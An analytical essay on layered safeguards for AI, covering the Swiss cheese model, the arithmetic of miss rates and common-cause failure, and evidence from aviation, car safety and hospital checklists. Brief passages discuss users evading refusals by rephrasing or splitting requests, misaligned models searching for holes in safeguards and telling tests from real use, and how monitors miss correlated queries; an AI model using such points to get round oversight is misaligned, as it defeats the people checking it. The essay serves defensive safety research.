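# Cheap, testable safeguards for AI systems and how to measure what each one adds

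## The idea of many small safeguards and its arithmetic

Layered defence, also called defence in depth, protects a system with several safeguards arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nuclear engineers, airlines, chemical companies and computer security teams work this way because none of them has found one measure that makes its technology safe. The US nuclear regulator wants enough independent layers that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) applies that definition to AI. Advanced AI shares three features that the paper identifies in fields using layered defence: failure does great damage, the system has many interacting parts, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

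Several researchers also argue from this practice that many modest measures together may make AI systems safe, though no single one will. A safeguard here is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its outputs, limiting the files that a software agent can edit, and checking who the customers are. Some safeguards are entirely outside the AI system, such as controls on the sale of reagents needed to make a biological weapon.

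Cost matters to the claim because developers choose which safeguards to install, and a safeguard that could halve a risk has no effect if nobody can afford to run it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists the cost of safety features among the background factors that decide how safe a technology becomes, because designers add more features when each one is cheaper.

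### Reason's Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered defence comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error. He compared each safeguard in a hospital, cockpit or plant to a slice of Swiss cheese, with its weaknesses as the holes. When a hazard gets through a hole in one slice, the next slice usually stops it. An accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up and let a hazard reach a victim. The holes also move. For example, a ward that had a careful second check on Monday may have lost it by Friday because the person who does the checking is off sick.

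Reason gave two explanations for the holes. Active failures are slips and violations by the people doing the work directly, such as a nurse who picks up the wrong vial. Latent conditions are faults in how the work is set up, and they can go unnoticed for months. An example is a pharmacy's habit of storing two drugs side by side in near-identical boxes. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues set out the four levels at which barriers can be missing or broken in Reason's theory: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and the influence of the organisation as a whole. A fault at a higher level can open holes in several slices at once. If a hospital cuts its staff, the nurses and the pharmacists who check their work are both tired, and the supervisors have no time to audit either group.

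The Swiss cheese model took about ten years to reach its familiar form. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces its development through several versions, with direct influence from John Wreathall, and places it in the intense debates of the 1980s among safety researchers such as Charles Perrow and Jens Rasmussen. The model is still a picture, with no scale for the size of a hole and no rule for how often the holes line up. These two quantities determine whether ten slices are much better than three.

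### Accident, misuse and the misaligned model

AI systems can cause harm in three different ways, and Reason's picture fits some of them better than others. An accident is unintended harm caused by a system's errors, such as when a chatbot invents a drug dose or a coding agent deletes the wrong files. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, perhaps by asking for help with a cyberattack. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so the danger comes from the system inside the safeguards.

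This division differs from the one in the most widely endorsed survey of the field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its "malfunctions" include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, so it groups accidents with misaligned models. Layered defence may do less about systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on employment and on people's capacity to decide for themselves.

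We separate accidents from the other two because accidents happen by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and notes that the model directs attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. The model suits errors by a tired nurse or a chatbot that occasionally gets a dose wrong, but it is a poor fit for a determined person, who looks for the holes. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. A capable misaligned model could search for holes in the same way, and Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A stack of safeguards that works well against accidents may therefore do poorly against a patient attacker, and a figure for how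 much a safeguard catches means little unless we know which of the three it was meant to catch.

### Who proposed the approach for AI

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed *Pragmatic AI Safety* in 2022 as a research programme to complement existing approaches. Its three pillars are that safety researchers should use the methods by which machine learning already makes progress on technical problems, avoid advancing general AI capabilities in the name of safety, and treat AI as part of a social system in which incentives, safety culture and protocols matter as much as algorithms. Hendrycks and Woodside also urged the field to spread its effort over many lines of work, as an investor spreads money over many assets.

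One reader disputed the comparison with investment, arguing that investors accept a lower expected return in exchange for less variance, whereas someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe cares only about how probable it is and might do best to put all their resources into the most promising line of research. The objection is stronger against diversified research than against layered safeguards, because running several safeguards at once lowers the probability of a catastrophe.

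Cleo Nardo built a proposal around that distinction later the same year. Nardo observed that almost everyone in the field favours diverse research, but usually in the hope that one line of research will be the solution. Nardo proposed installing the products of all the lines together, and called this "hodge-podge alignment". Researchers would list every known method as a "primitive", record at which stage of building an AI system it applies, write it as modular code, and then test combinations, which Nardo called assemblages. The model was cryptography, where engineers build secure systems from standard components and replace a component when somebody breaks it.

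Nardo gave two main reasons why a combination of methods might work where its parts do not. Perhaps one of twenty methods is fully reliable and nobody knows which, so installing all twenty is enough, provided they do not interfere with one another. Or perhaps all twenty are unreliable, but at least one will catch any given failure, which requires that they do not all miss the same ones. Critics immediately challenged this. One replied that most ideas for aligning AI break down on the same hard cases, for much the same reasons. Another pointed out that Reason's model starts from a working system which accidents then disturb, while a misaligned model has no safe normal state to return to, and that nobody would expect to get a working fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty that do not work. Nardo's defenders answered that layering suits measures which contain or limit a system whose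 aims may be wrong, and was never meant to give the system the right aims. That seems the sounder reading, though it makes the proposal considerably narrower.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published in January 2025, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues for layered defence and against the plan to build an AI system that is expert in AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He expects companies to have put capable agents to work across the economy before such a system exists, leaving no pause in which it could solve the problem. He also doesn't expect a single brilliant insight to solve it. He thinks safety will take many layers and a lot of infrastructure, as computer security did, and infrastructure changes slowly. Researchers knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used function for checking that data is intact. Practical attacks appeared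 in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020. Aviation safety also improved slowly, with deaths per passenger kilometre taking 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Barak thinks AI developers don't have 50 years, and that they lack a single outcome as easy to count as a safe landing.

Barak gives good reason to start adding layers of safeguards early, but he does not show that they will be enough. In computer security, which he uses as a comparison, well-defended organisations still suffer break-ins.

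By 2026 the idea was close to orthodox. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies for their report, which includes its own Swiss cheese diagram. They compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. Their example combines a safety-trained model with an input filter, an output filter and a monitor over the whole system. They also report that there is little evidence on how well such safeguards work across the varied conditions of real use. Samuel Bowman's plan to surround models with "bumpers", repeated checks that detect and correct misalignment, is a similar idea.

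### The multiplication rule

The miss rate of a safeguard is the share of dangerous cases that it fails to stop. If safeguards fail independently of one another, their miss rates multiply. Two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. For n safeguards with miss rates m₁ to mₙ, the share of the original risk that remains is

R = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

The same rule applies to weak safeguards, which is why combining many of them is appealing. Suppose each of ten safeguards cuts the risk by only 20%, and so has a miss rate of 0.8. Few people would rely on one of them alone, but together they cut the risk to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level. Getting it below 1% takes 21 such safeguards.

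Each new safeguard adds less than the one before, at least by one way of counting. The marginal safety gain of a safeguard is the fall in risk from adding it to those already in place. If Rₖ is the risk that remains with k safeguards, then

absolute gain = Rₖ₋₁ − Rₖ

relative gain = (Rₖ₋₁ − Rₖ) / Rₖ₋₁

The first of the ten safeguards cuts the risk from 100% to 80%, a reduction of 20 percentage points. The tenth cuts it from 13.4% to 10.7%, a reduction of 2.7 points. Each removes a fifth of the remaining risk, but less risk remains by the time the tenth is added. If the safeguards were reordered, whichever came last would remove the 2.7 points, so a safeguard's marginal gain depends on the safeguards already in place.

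Which of the two measures to use depends on the harm. Suppose an AI service would cause 1,000 minor frauds a year without any protection, and each safeguard stops 20% of the frauds that get past the earlier ones. The first safeguard prevents 200 frauds and the tenth prevents 27, so if both cost the same, the tenth costs over seven times as much per fraud prevented. At some point the money is better spent elsewhere. The relative measure is the right one for a harm that must not happen even once. Hendrycks and Mazeika express it in "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If catastrophes arrive at random at a steady rate, each additional nine makes the average wait before the first one ten times as long. A 20% safeguard adds about 0.1 of a nine and lengthens the expected wait by a quarter, whether it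 is added first or tenth. Diminishing returns are therefore no reason to leave out a tenth safeguard against permanent harm, even though they make a tenth fraud filter a poor use of money.

False alarms accumulate by the same arithmetic. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. Ten independent filters that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of them. Nardo similarly guessed that an assemblage would become safer but less competent as it grew. A stack of safeguards that needs little computing may therefore still turn away many users.

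Probabilities compound over repeated attempts as they do over layered safeguards, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If a refusal-trained model fails to refuse on one attempt in a hundred, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection reverses this advantage, since an attacker has to beat a refusal only once but has to escape notice on every query. If a monitor flags 5% of the queries in a dangerous project, the chance of getting through 50 queries unflagged is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Both figures assume independence, which fails if, for example, the monitor can't detect a certain style of request and so misses every query written that way.

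### Routes that no safeguard covers

This arithmetic assumes that every safeguard acts on the whole risk, but real safeguards rarely do. A filter on a company's chat service doesn't reduce the risk from a stolen copy of the model running on someone else's computers, no matter how many more filters the company adds.

Suppose that 15% of the original risk runs by a route that none of the ten safeguards covers. If each safeguard removes 20% of the remaining risk it covers, together they shrink the other 85% to about 9.1%. Adding the uncovered 15% leaves 24.1% of the original risk, more than twice the 10.7% that would remain if the safeguards covered every route. The table shows how the risk changes in both cases as safeguards are added, in percentages of the original risk.

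| Safeguards in place | Risk left, everything covered | Absolute gain of the latest | Risk left, 15% uncovered | Absolute gain of the latest | Relative gain of the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 83.0 | 17.0 | 17.0% |
| 2 | 64.0 | 16.0 | 69.4 | 13.6 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 32.8 | 8.2 | 42.9 | 7.0 | 14.0% |
| 10 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 24.1 | 2.3 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 1.5% |

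With full coverage, the relative gain from each new safeguard stays at 20%, but with a gap it falls towards zero, because more and more of the remaining risk lies in the gap, where the new safeguard has no effect. The risk never drops below 15%, however many layers the system's owners add, so the system never reaches one nine of reliability in Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms.

The gap also changes what to build next. After eight safeguards, the covered routes carry 14.3% of the original risk, slightly less than the uncovered one. From then on, a measure that removes 20% of the risk on the uncovered route reduces the total more than another that removes 20% on the covered routes. After ten safeguards, the reductions would be 3.0 and 1.8 percentage points respectively. A team that keeps improving filters because it knows how to build and test them will be working on the smaller part of the risk,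 and its test results won't show this.

### Common-cause failure

Even when every safeguard covers the whole risk, the multiplication rule holds only if the safeguards miss cases independently, which is a strong assumption. In general, the chance that two safeguards both miss a case is the first safeguard's miss rate times the second's miss rate *on the cases the first has missed*. That second rate equals the second safeguard's ordinary miss rate only if the two are independent. If two filters each miss 10% of requests, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from zero, if they never miss the same request, to 10%, if they always do. The multiplication rule gives 1%, but measuring each filter separately cannot show where in that range the pair lies.

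Correlated failure is the tendency of safeguards to fail on the same cases more often than they would if they failed independently. Its most extreme form is common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables several safeguards at once. Ee and colleagues recount a case from January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the last one held. If each mechanism had a one in a hundred chance of failing, multiplying those chances would put the probability of any given three failing at one in a million. But all three failed because the bomb fell from a disintegrating aircraft, the kind of accident the mechanisms were meant to guard against.

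Reliability engineers have a simple way of putting this into numbers, the beta-factor model, which grew out of work on nuclear plants in the 1970s. Let each of n safeguards fail with probability p. The model splits p into two parts. A fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a shared cause that takes out all n together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes peculiar to that safeguard. All n then fail either because the shared cause strikes, with probability βp, or because each fails for its own reasons, with probability (1 − β)p multiplied by itself n times:

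joint failure ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The sum is approximate because it ignores mixtures and overlaps of the two, which are negligible when p is small.

If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures instead come from a cause shared by all ten (β = 0.1), that cause makes them all fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Independent failures add only 0.09¹⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The stack therefore fails about one time in a hundred, which is a hundred million times as often as the multiplication rule predicts.

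| Safeguards, each failing 1 time in 10 | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0107 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

The second safeguard is well worth adding in every column. But with β at 0.1, the third brings the joint failure rate almost to its floor of βp, and the next seven together reduce it by less than 7%. Lowering it further requires either reducing β by making the safeguards less alike, or finding and removing the shared cause. Halving β halves the joint failure rate, which adding more safeguards of the same kind cannot do.

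The model is crude because it treats all shared causes as one that disables every safeguard, whereas a real shared cause may disable four of ten. Engineers devised it for sets of identical parts, such as standby pumps, whose failure records let them estimate β, often at a few per cent. Nobody has comparable records for AI safeguards, so a β of 0.1 is only an illustration. The floor on the total failure probability still applies to them. If even a small part of each safeguard's failures has a common cause, that part soon dominates the total as safeguards are added.

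AI safeguards can share a common source of failure. A filter may run on the same underlying model as the assistant it watches, or developers may have trained several monitors on the same collection of known attacks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys safety for world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to an action. For machines that act in the physical world, it recommends layers that rest on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or mistaken map cannot defeat them all. How far current alignment techniques share their failure conditions is an empirical question, which Leonard Dung and Florian Mai have analysed technique by technique.

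### When a layer may count as independent

Chemical engineers have had to turn these cautions into a working rule, because they multiply failure rates to decide whether a plant is safe enough to run. In their method, called layer of protection analysis, an analyst takes one scenario at a time, from a single initiating event to a single bad outcome, and estimates how often the initiating event occurs. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by each protective layer's probability of failing when needed, and compares the result with how often the company will tolerate the bad outcome.

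Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, and the vessel will then burst unless a safeguard works. An operator who responds to a temperature alarm fails one time in ten. An automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, and so does a relief valve. Multiplying the yearly rate of cooling failures by the three safeguards' failure rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 bursts per year, or one in a million years.

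The analyst may multiply in this way only if each layer qualifies as an independent protection layer, and the usual conditions are strict:

- It must be specific, which means able by itself to stop the outcome in this scenario.
- It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer that the analysis counts.
- It must be dependable, with a known probability of failure. By custom the layer has to work at least nine times in ten to earn any credit.
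- It must be auditable, so that inspectors can test it and confirm that it still performs as claimed.

If the alarm and the automatic shutdown in the example read the same temperature sensor, they fail the second condition as a pair. The analyst then credits only the shutdown, and the estimated risk rises tenfold, to one burst vessel in 100,000 years. The alarm stays installed because it may well help, but the analyst leaves it out of the multiplication.

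Training, warning signs, written procedures and routine maintenance all make accidents at chemical plants rarer, but analysts do not normally count any of them as layers of protection. They would not count the ten safeguards that each remove 20% of a risk either, because a layer is customarily expected to work nine times in ten and each of these works only two times in ten. In this respect, the proposal for AI is more permissive than the practice it resembles. Chemical engineers multiply the failure probabilities of a few strong layers that they have checked are independent, and treat the weaker measures as a bonus. Multiplying many weak ones requires better evidence of independence than a plant needs, because each added safeguard brings another assumption about how the safeguards fail together.

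Whether a safeguard is independent of the initiating event also depends on which of the three sources of harm is involved. When a stranger tries to misuse an aligned model, the model's refusal training can count as a layer. When the initiating event is that training has produced a misaligned model, refusal training is part of the failure, and an analyst following the chemical industry's rule would give it no credit. The analyst would also give no credit to a monitor that runs on a copy of that model until someone had measured how often the model and the monitor fail together.

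## What small measures achieved in aviation, cars and medicine

Airlines, car makers and hospitals have spent decades adding modest safeguards and tracking deaths. Their records show how much small measures can achieve together, and whether the gain came from most of them or only a few. They also show how often a measure that did very well in its first trial achieved less when other people tried it.

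### How US airlines chose their measures

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. To meet it, government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), with members from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA, the manufacturers, the airlines and the pilots' unions. Membership was voluntary, but each organisation sent officials senior enough to commit it to specific actions.

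Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the method in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST listed the fatal accidents and aircraft losses of US airlines from 1987 to 1996, assigned each to a single type, and began with the types that killed the most people. One was "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or the sea. An analysis team reconstructed ten well-documented accidents of this type, event by event, noted every mistaken action or omission, and proposed measures against each. This produced 106 possible measures, each scored for likely effectiveness.

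An implementation team then assessed whether each measure was technically feasible, affordable, workable in daily operations, achievable on schedule, possible without lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public. This review led to eight projects. For accidents during approach and landing, the analysts proposed 192 measures, and the implementation team condensed the best into five more projects.

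A permanent data group ranked the surviving projects against one another. It gave each past accident a severity score and estimated how far each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. In simplified form, if s is the severity of each of n past accidents and e is the fraction by which a project would have cut the chance of that accident, then

project's score = (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

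Suppose the record contains three accidents with severities of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A warning device that would have cut the chance of the first by 80%, with no effect on the other two, scores 0.8 out of a total severity of 2, or 40%. CAST weighed such estimates against cost, insisted on a good "return on safety", and turned down expensive measures that would have added little.

According to its own slides, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team included 70 of more than 900 proposed measures in its plan. These included a system that warns pilots of rising ground, standard operating procedures, and training for air traffic controllers. Matthews estimated the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings in accident costs at more than $670 million a year. Both estimates come from inside the programme, but the savings would exceed the cost even if the estimates were far off.

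CAST's slides show that the five-year average rate of fatal accidents per departure fell by 82% between 1996 and 2007, which met the target. Matthews gives a reduction of 73%, but this is the data group's estimate of how much risk the measures had removed by 2007, not a count of accidents. The slides give a nearly identical figure, 74%, as a projection for 2020, so it is unclear how much of this estimated reduction had occurred by 2007.

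It is also unclear how much of the fall in accidents CAST caused. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits the team's measures with an 83% fall in the fatality rate. The reference entry *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, which draws on a 2016 FAA fact sheet, gives the same percentage for 1998 to 2008 but also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. CAST also began after an unusually bad run of accidents, so the rate would probably have dropped somewhat even if nobody had done anything.

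The record is even weaker evidence about any single measure. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, counted 85 fatal accidents in US commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997, or fewer than nine a year, which is too few to show whether a particular measure works. The auditors recommended that the teams track other indicators, and found that only one of the five teams then installing measures had chosen any. The effect of turbulence measures was easier to detect because turbulence injures people far more often than it kills them. Matthews pointed to a fall in turbulence accidents after airlines adopted better practices in 2003. Aviation is therefore good evidence for a package of carefully chosen measures, but weak evidence that all 70 of them mattered.

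### Seat belts and the other car technologies

Car crashes kill enough people that researchers can estimate the effect of each safety technology separately. Kahane (2015) did this for the United States from 1960 to 2012 in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. He worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, which had by then published 82 evaluations of individual standards and technologies. A typical evaluation compares deaths in cars of the same model built just before and just after it got a feature such as air bags.

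Kahane's method starts with the people who died and calculates how many more would have died without each safety technology, removing one at a time. One example starts with 381 belted drivers who died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags and steering columns that collapse on impact. NHTSA estimates that air bags cut such deaths by 25.3%, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Seat belts cut deaths by 42%, so without belts as well, 879 would have died. Collapsible columns cut deaths by 12.1%, so without any of the three, 1,000 would have died. Together the three technologies saved 619 drivers, and Kahane credits 129 to air bags, 369 to belts and 121 to steering columns.

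Kahane removes the newest technology first and acknowledges that another order would leave the total unchanged but could divide it differently among the technologies. The difference can be large. If air bags had come first and the percentages had stayed the same, air bags would have saved 253 of the 1,000, and the columns, coming last, only 52.

Over the whole period he arrives at 613,501 lives saved, divided as follows.

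| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 53.7% |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13.0% |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 7.0% |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 6.9% |
| Softer instrument panels and head protection | 34,477 | 5.6% |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 | 5.3% |
| Better brakes | 18,350 | 3.0% |
| Seven others together | 33,690 | 5.5% |

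Seat belts saved more lives than all the other technologies combined, and the top four groups of technologies account for four-fifths of the total. The seven smallest groups, which include child seats and reflective tape on lorry trailers, together saved about a tenth as many people as belts did. Still, the technologies other than belts saved about 284,000 people, so stopping at belts would have been a serious mistake. Some of the smaller totals are also small only because the technology is new. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, saved 1,362 people in 2012, when only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it.

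Seat belts also show that a safeguard does nothing until people use it. The number of lives they saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, the steepest rise in the record, because state laws made people buckle belts that had been in their cars for years. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that another 2,804 people would have lived that year if everyone had worn a belt, slightly more than the 2,573 saved by frontal air bags.

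Kahane's list also includes a technology only if NHTSA's evaluations found a statistically significant fall in deaths. He reviewed side marker lamps, daytime running lights and four-wheel antilock brakes, among others, but left them out of the tally of lives saved. Some of these devices may still be worth their cost because they prevent injuries or minor crashes. Engineers had plausible reasons to expect benefits from all of them, and only the crash data could show which ones saved lives.

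Vehicle technology accounts for roughly half of the improvement in road safety. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile travelled fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, to 19% of the 1960 rate. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles and greater belt use cut the risk to 44% of its old level, and that other factors, including better roads, emergency medicine, less drunk driving and an ageing population, cut it to 43%. Multiplying these two figures gives 19%, but this doesn't confirm the multiplication rule, because Kahane obtained the 43% by dividing 19% by 44%.

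### Two hospital programmes and their later tests

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist costs very little to use. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut, check that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and count the sponges.

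In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, ranging from one in Seattle to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital introduced the checklist within a month.

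The study had no control group because the researchers feared that staff in operating rooms randomly assigned the checklist would carry the new habits into the others. They kept the study under a year so that slow background improvement could not explain so large a change. But the cause of the improvement is hard to identify from the results. In one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of patients, which could explain why wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. In another, staff carried out six key safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork may explain that, as may chance or the Hawthorne effect, which is people's tendency to work better when they know they are being studied.

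A much larger test took place in Ontario, where the health ministry made hospitals report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Nearly all of them adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering over 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

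Poor use of the checklist is one explanation. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after the first few months, but they were reporting on themselves and the figures were public. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial on the study, and The Hospitalist covered it under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams completed the whole list in only 39% of operations, even though it was mandatory. Patients whose teams completed it died far less often, although this may partly be because teams skip items in emergencies, when patients are in more danger. Ontario also did not require team training, whereas the eight original hospitals had local leaders, lectures and visits from the investigators.

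Urbach and colleagues also offer explanations that give checklists less credit. One is that the original hospitals knew they were in a study. Another is that, among the thousands of hospitals adopting checklists, some will improve by luck, and those hospitals are more likely to publish their results.

The two results are closer than they look. Ontario's figures included a great deal of day surgery, where few patients die and a checklist has little to prevent. In Haynes's four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was also not statistically significant. Ontario's data rule out a fall in deaths anywhere near half, but they are compatible with a cut of up to 20% in the odds of death, and also with a slight rise. Even the fall that Urbach and colleagues measured, if it was real, would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, an excellent result for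 reading a list aloud. Detecting a fall of that size reliably takes roughly 290,000 operations before and the same number after, almost three times as many as Ontario had. This is a general difficulty for the case for small measures, because safeguards with smaller effects need larger tests.

In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported similar results from a programme to prevent infections in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Staff adopted five habits when using central venous catheters, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein: washing their hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin, and removing catheters that the patient no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months, though this study also had no control group.

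England copied the programme from 2009 under the name "Matching Michigan". Julian Bion and colleagues brought over 200 intensive care units into it in stages, to compare trained units with those still waiting for training. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, but they were already falling before the training and fell no faster after it. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care declined in parallel, which the training could not have caused. Bion and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to a trend already under way. The government had for years put heavy pressure on English hospitals to reduce bloodstream infections. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed some of the units and found staff who thought they already followed the programme's practices, and units that counted infections in different ways.

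The five habits may still be useful, and may well have been driving England's trend, since many units had adopted them earlier. A later comparison also found that deaths among older patients in intensive care fell more in Michigan than in neighbouring states. But the English study undermines the practice of crediting a programme with everything that improves after it starts. If England had trained all its units on the same day, the programme would have appeared very successful.

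### Safeguards that add complexity

A safeguard can also make a system more dangerous. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee or quickly understand (interactive complexity) and trouble spreads before anyone can stop it (tight coupling). Each safety device is one more part that can fail and interact with the others. The number of pairs to check for interactions grows from 45 with ten safeguards to 190 with twenty. Perrow also thought that safety devices tempt managers to run a system faster or closer to its limits.

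The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit supports his argument. Its builders added metal plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel late in the design, as extra protection in case the fuel melted. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Aviation is the obvious counterexample. US commercial flying has become much more complex since the 1960s and also much safer, according to Clearfield and Tilcsik, who draw on their book *Meltdown* (2018). They credit management and design. Airlines trained junior officers to challenge their captains, and the industry learned from near misses. Boeing kept the 737's two control columns linked, so that if one pilot pulls back in a panic, the other sees it and probably feels it. Such measures make a system easier to understand, which Perrow's argument allows for.

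The 737 later also became evidence for Perrow's argument. Boeing added software to the MAX version that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had told pilots almost nothing about it. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

It seems that adding safeguards need not make a system less safe, but someone has to test them in combination. CAST reviewed its proposals both individually and for how they would work together, and adopted fewer than one in twelve. Cleo Nardo's plan to install every available alignment method at once would need the same kind of screening.

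### Drivers who take more risk

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers will speed more if safer cars make speeding less dangerous. Researchers now call this behaviour risk compensation. Peltzman used trends from before the federal safety standards to project how many people would have died on American roads without them, and found that the actual number of deaths was no lower. His data suggested that the standards had saved some people inside cars but had also led to more pedestrian deaths.

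Kahane's figures cannot directly refute the idea that people drive less carefully in safer cars, because he assumes that they would have driven the same way in less safe ones. Some of the evaluations behind his figures also compare people in the same crash. This comparison measures how well a belt protects its wearer, but not whether belted drivers crash more often.

The figures suggest two reasons to doubt that drivers cancel out the whole gain. First, Peltzman's data ended in 1972, when by Kahane's estimate safety technology was preventing only about 5% of occupant deaths, and a projection from earlier trends could easily miss an effect so small. Second, the risk due to vehicles roughly halved from 1983 to 2012. If more reckless driving had cancelled this out, Kahane's index of all other factors would have had to double. It fell from 51 to 43, although better medicine and less drunk driving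 could be hiding some compensation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea more directly in 2003 by comparing US states that passed seat belt laws at different times. They found no significant evidence that greater belt use led to more deaths among people outside the car, though they estimated a smaller benefit from belts than NHTSA had.

Antilock brakes are the strongest evidence for Peltzman's argument. In a trial in Munich, taxi drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues with ordinary brakes and had about as many accidents. This is probably because drivers can feel better brakes at every bend and respond by driving faster, whereas they don't notice a collapsible steering column until they crash. If so, risk compensation matters most for safeguards that people notice and rely on. For example, a company that trusts its output filter might release an AI model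 that it would otherwise have held back.

Some safeguards cause harm even when nobody changes their behaviour. Frontal air bags, especially pre-2007 designs, can endanger children who sit in front of them. NHTSA learned this by continuing to study air bags after they went into production, and manufacturers then redesigned them.

### The conditions behind the successes

The successful programmes had frequent failures that were mild enough to survive, honest data about those failures, and time to fix the problems the data revealed. AI meets these conditions unevenly.

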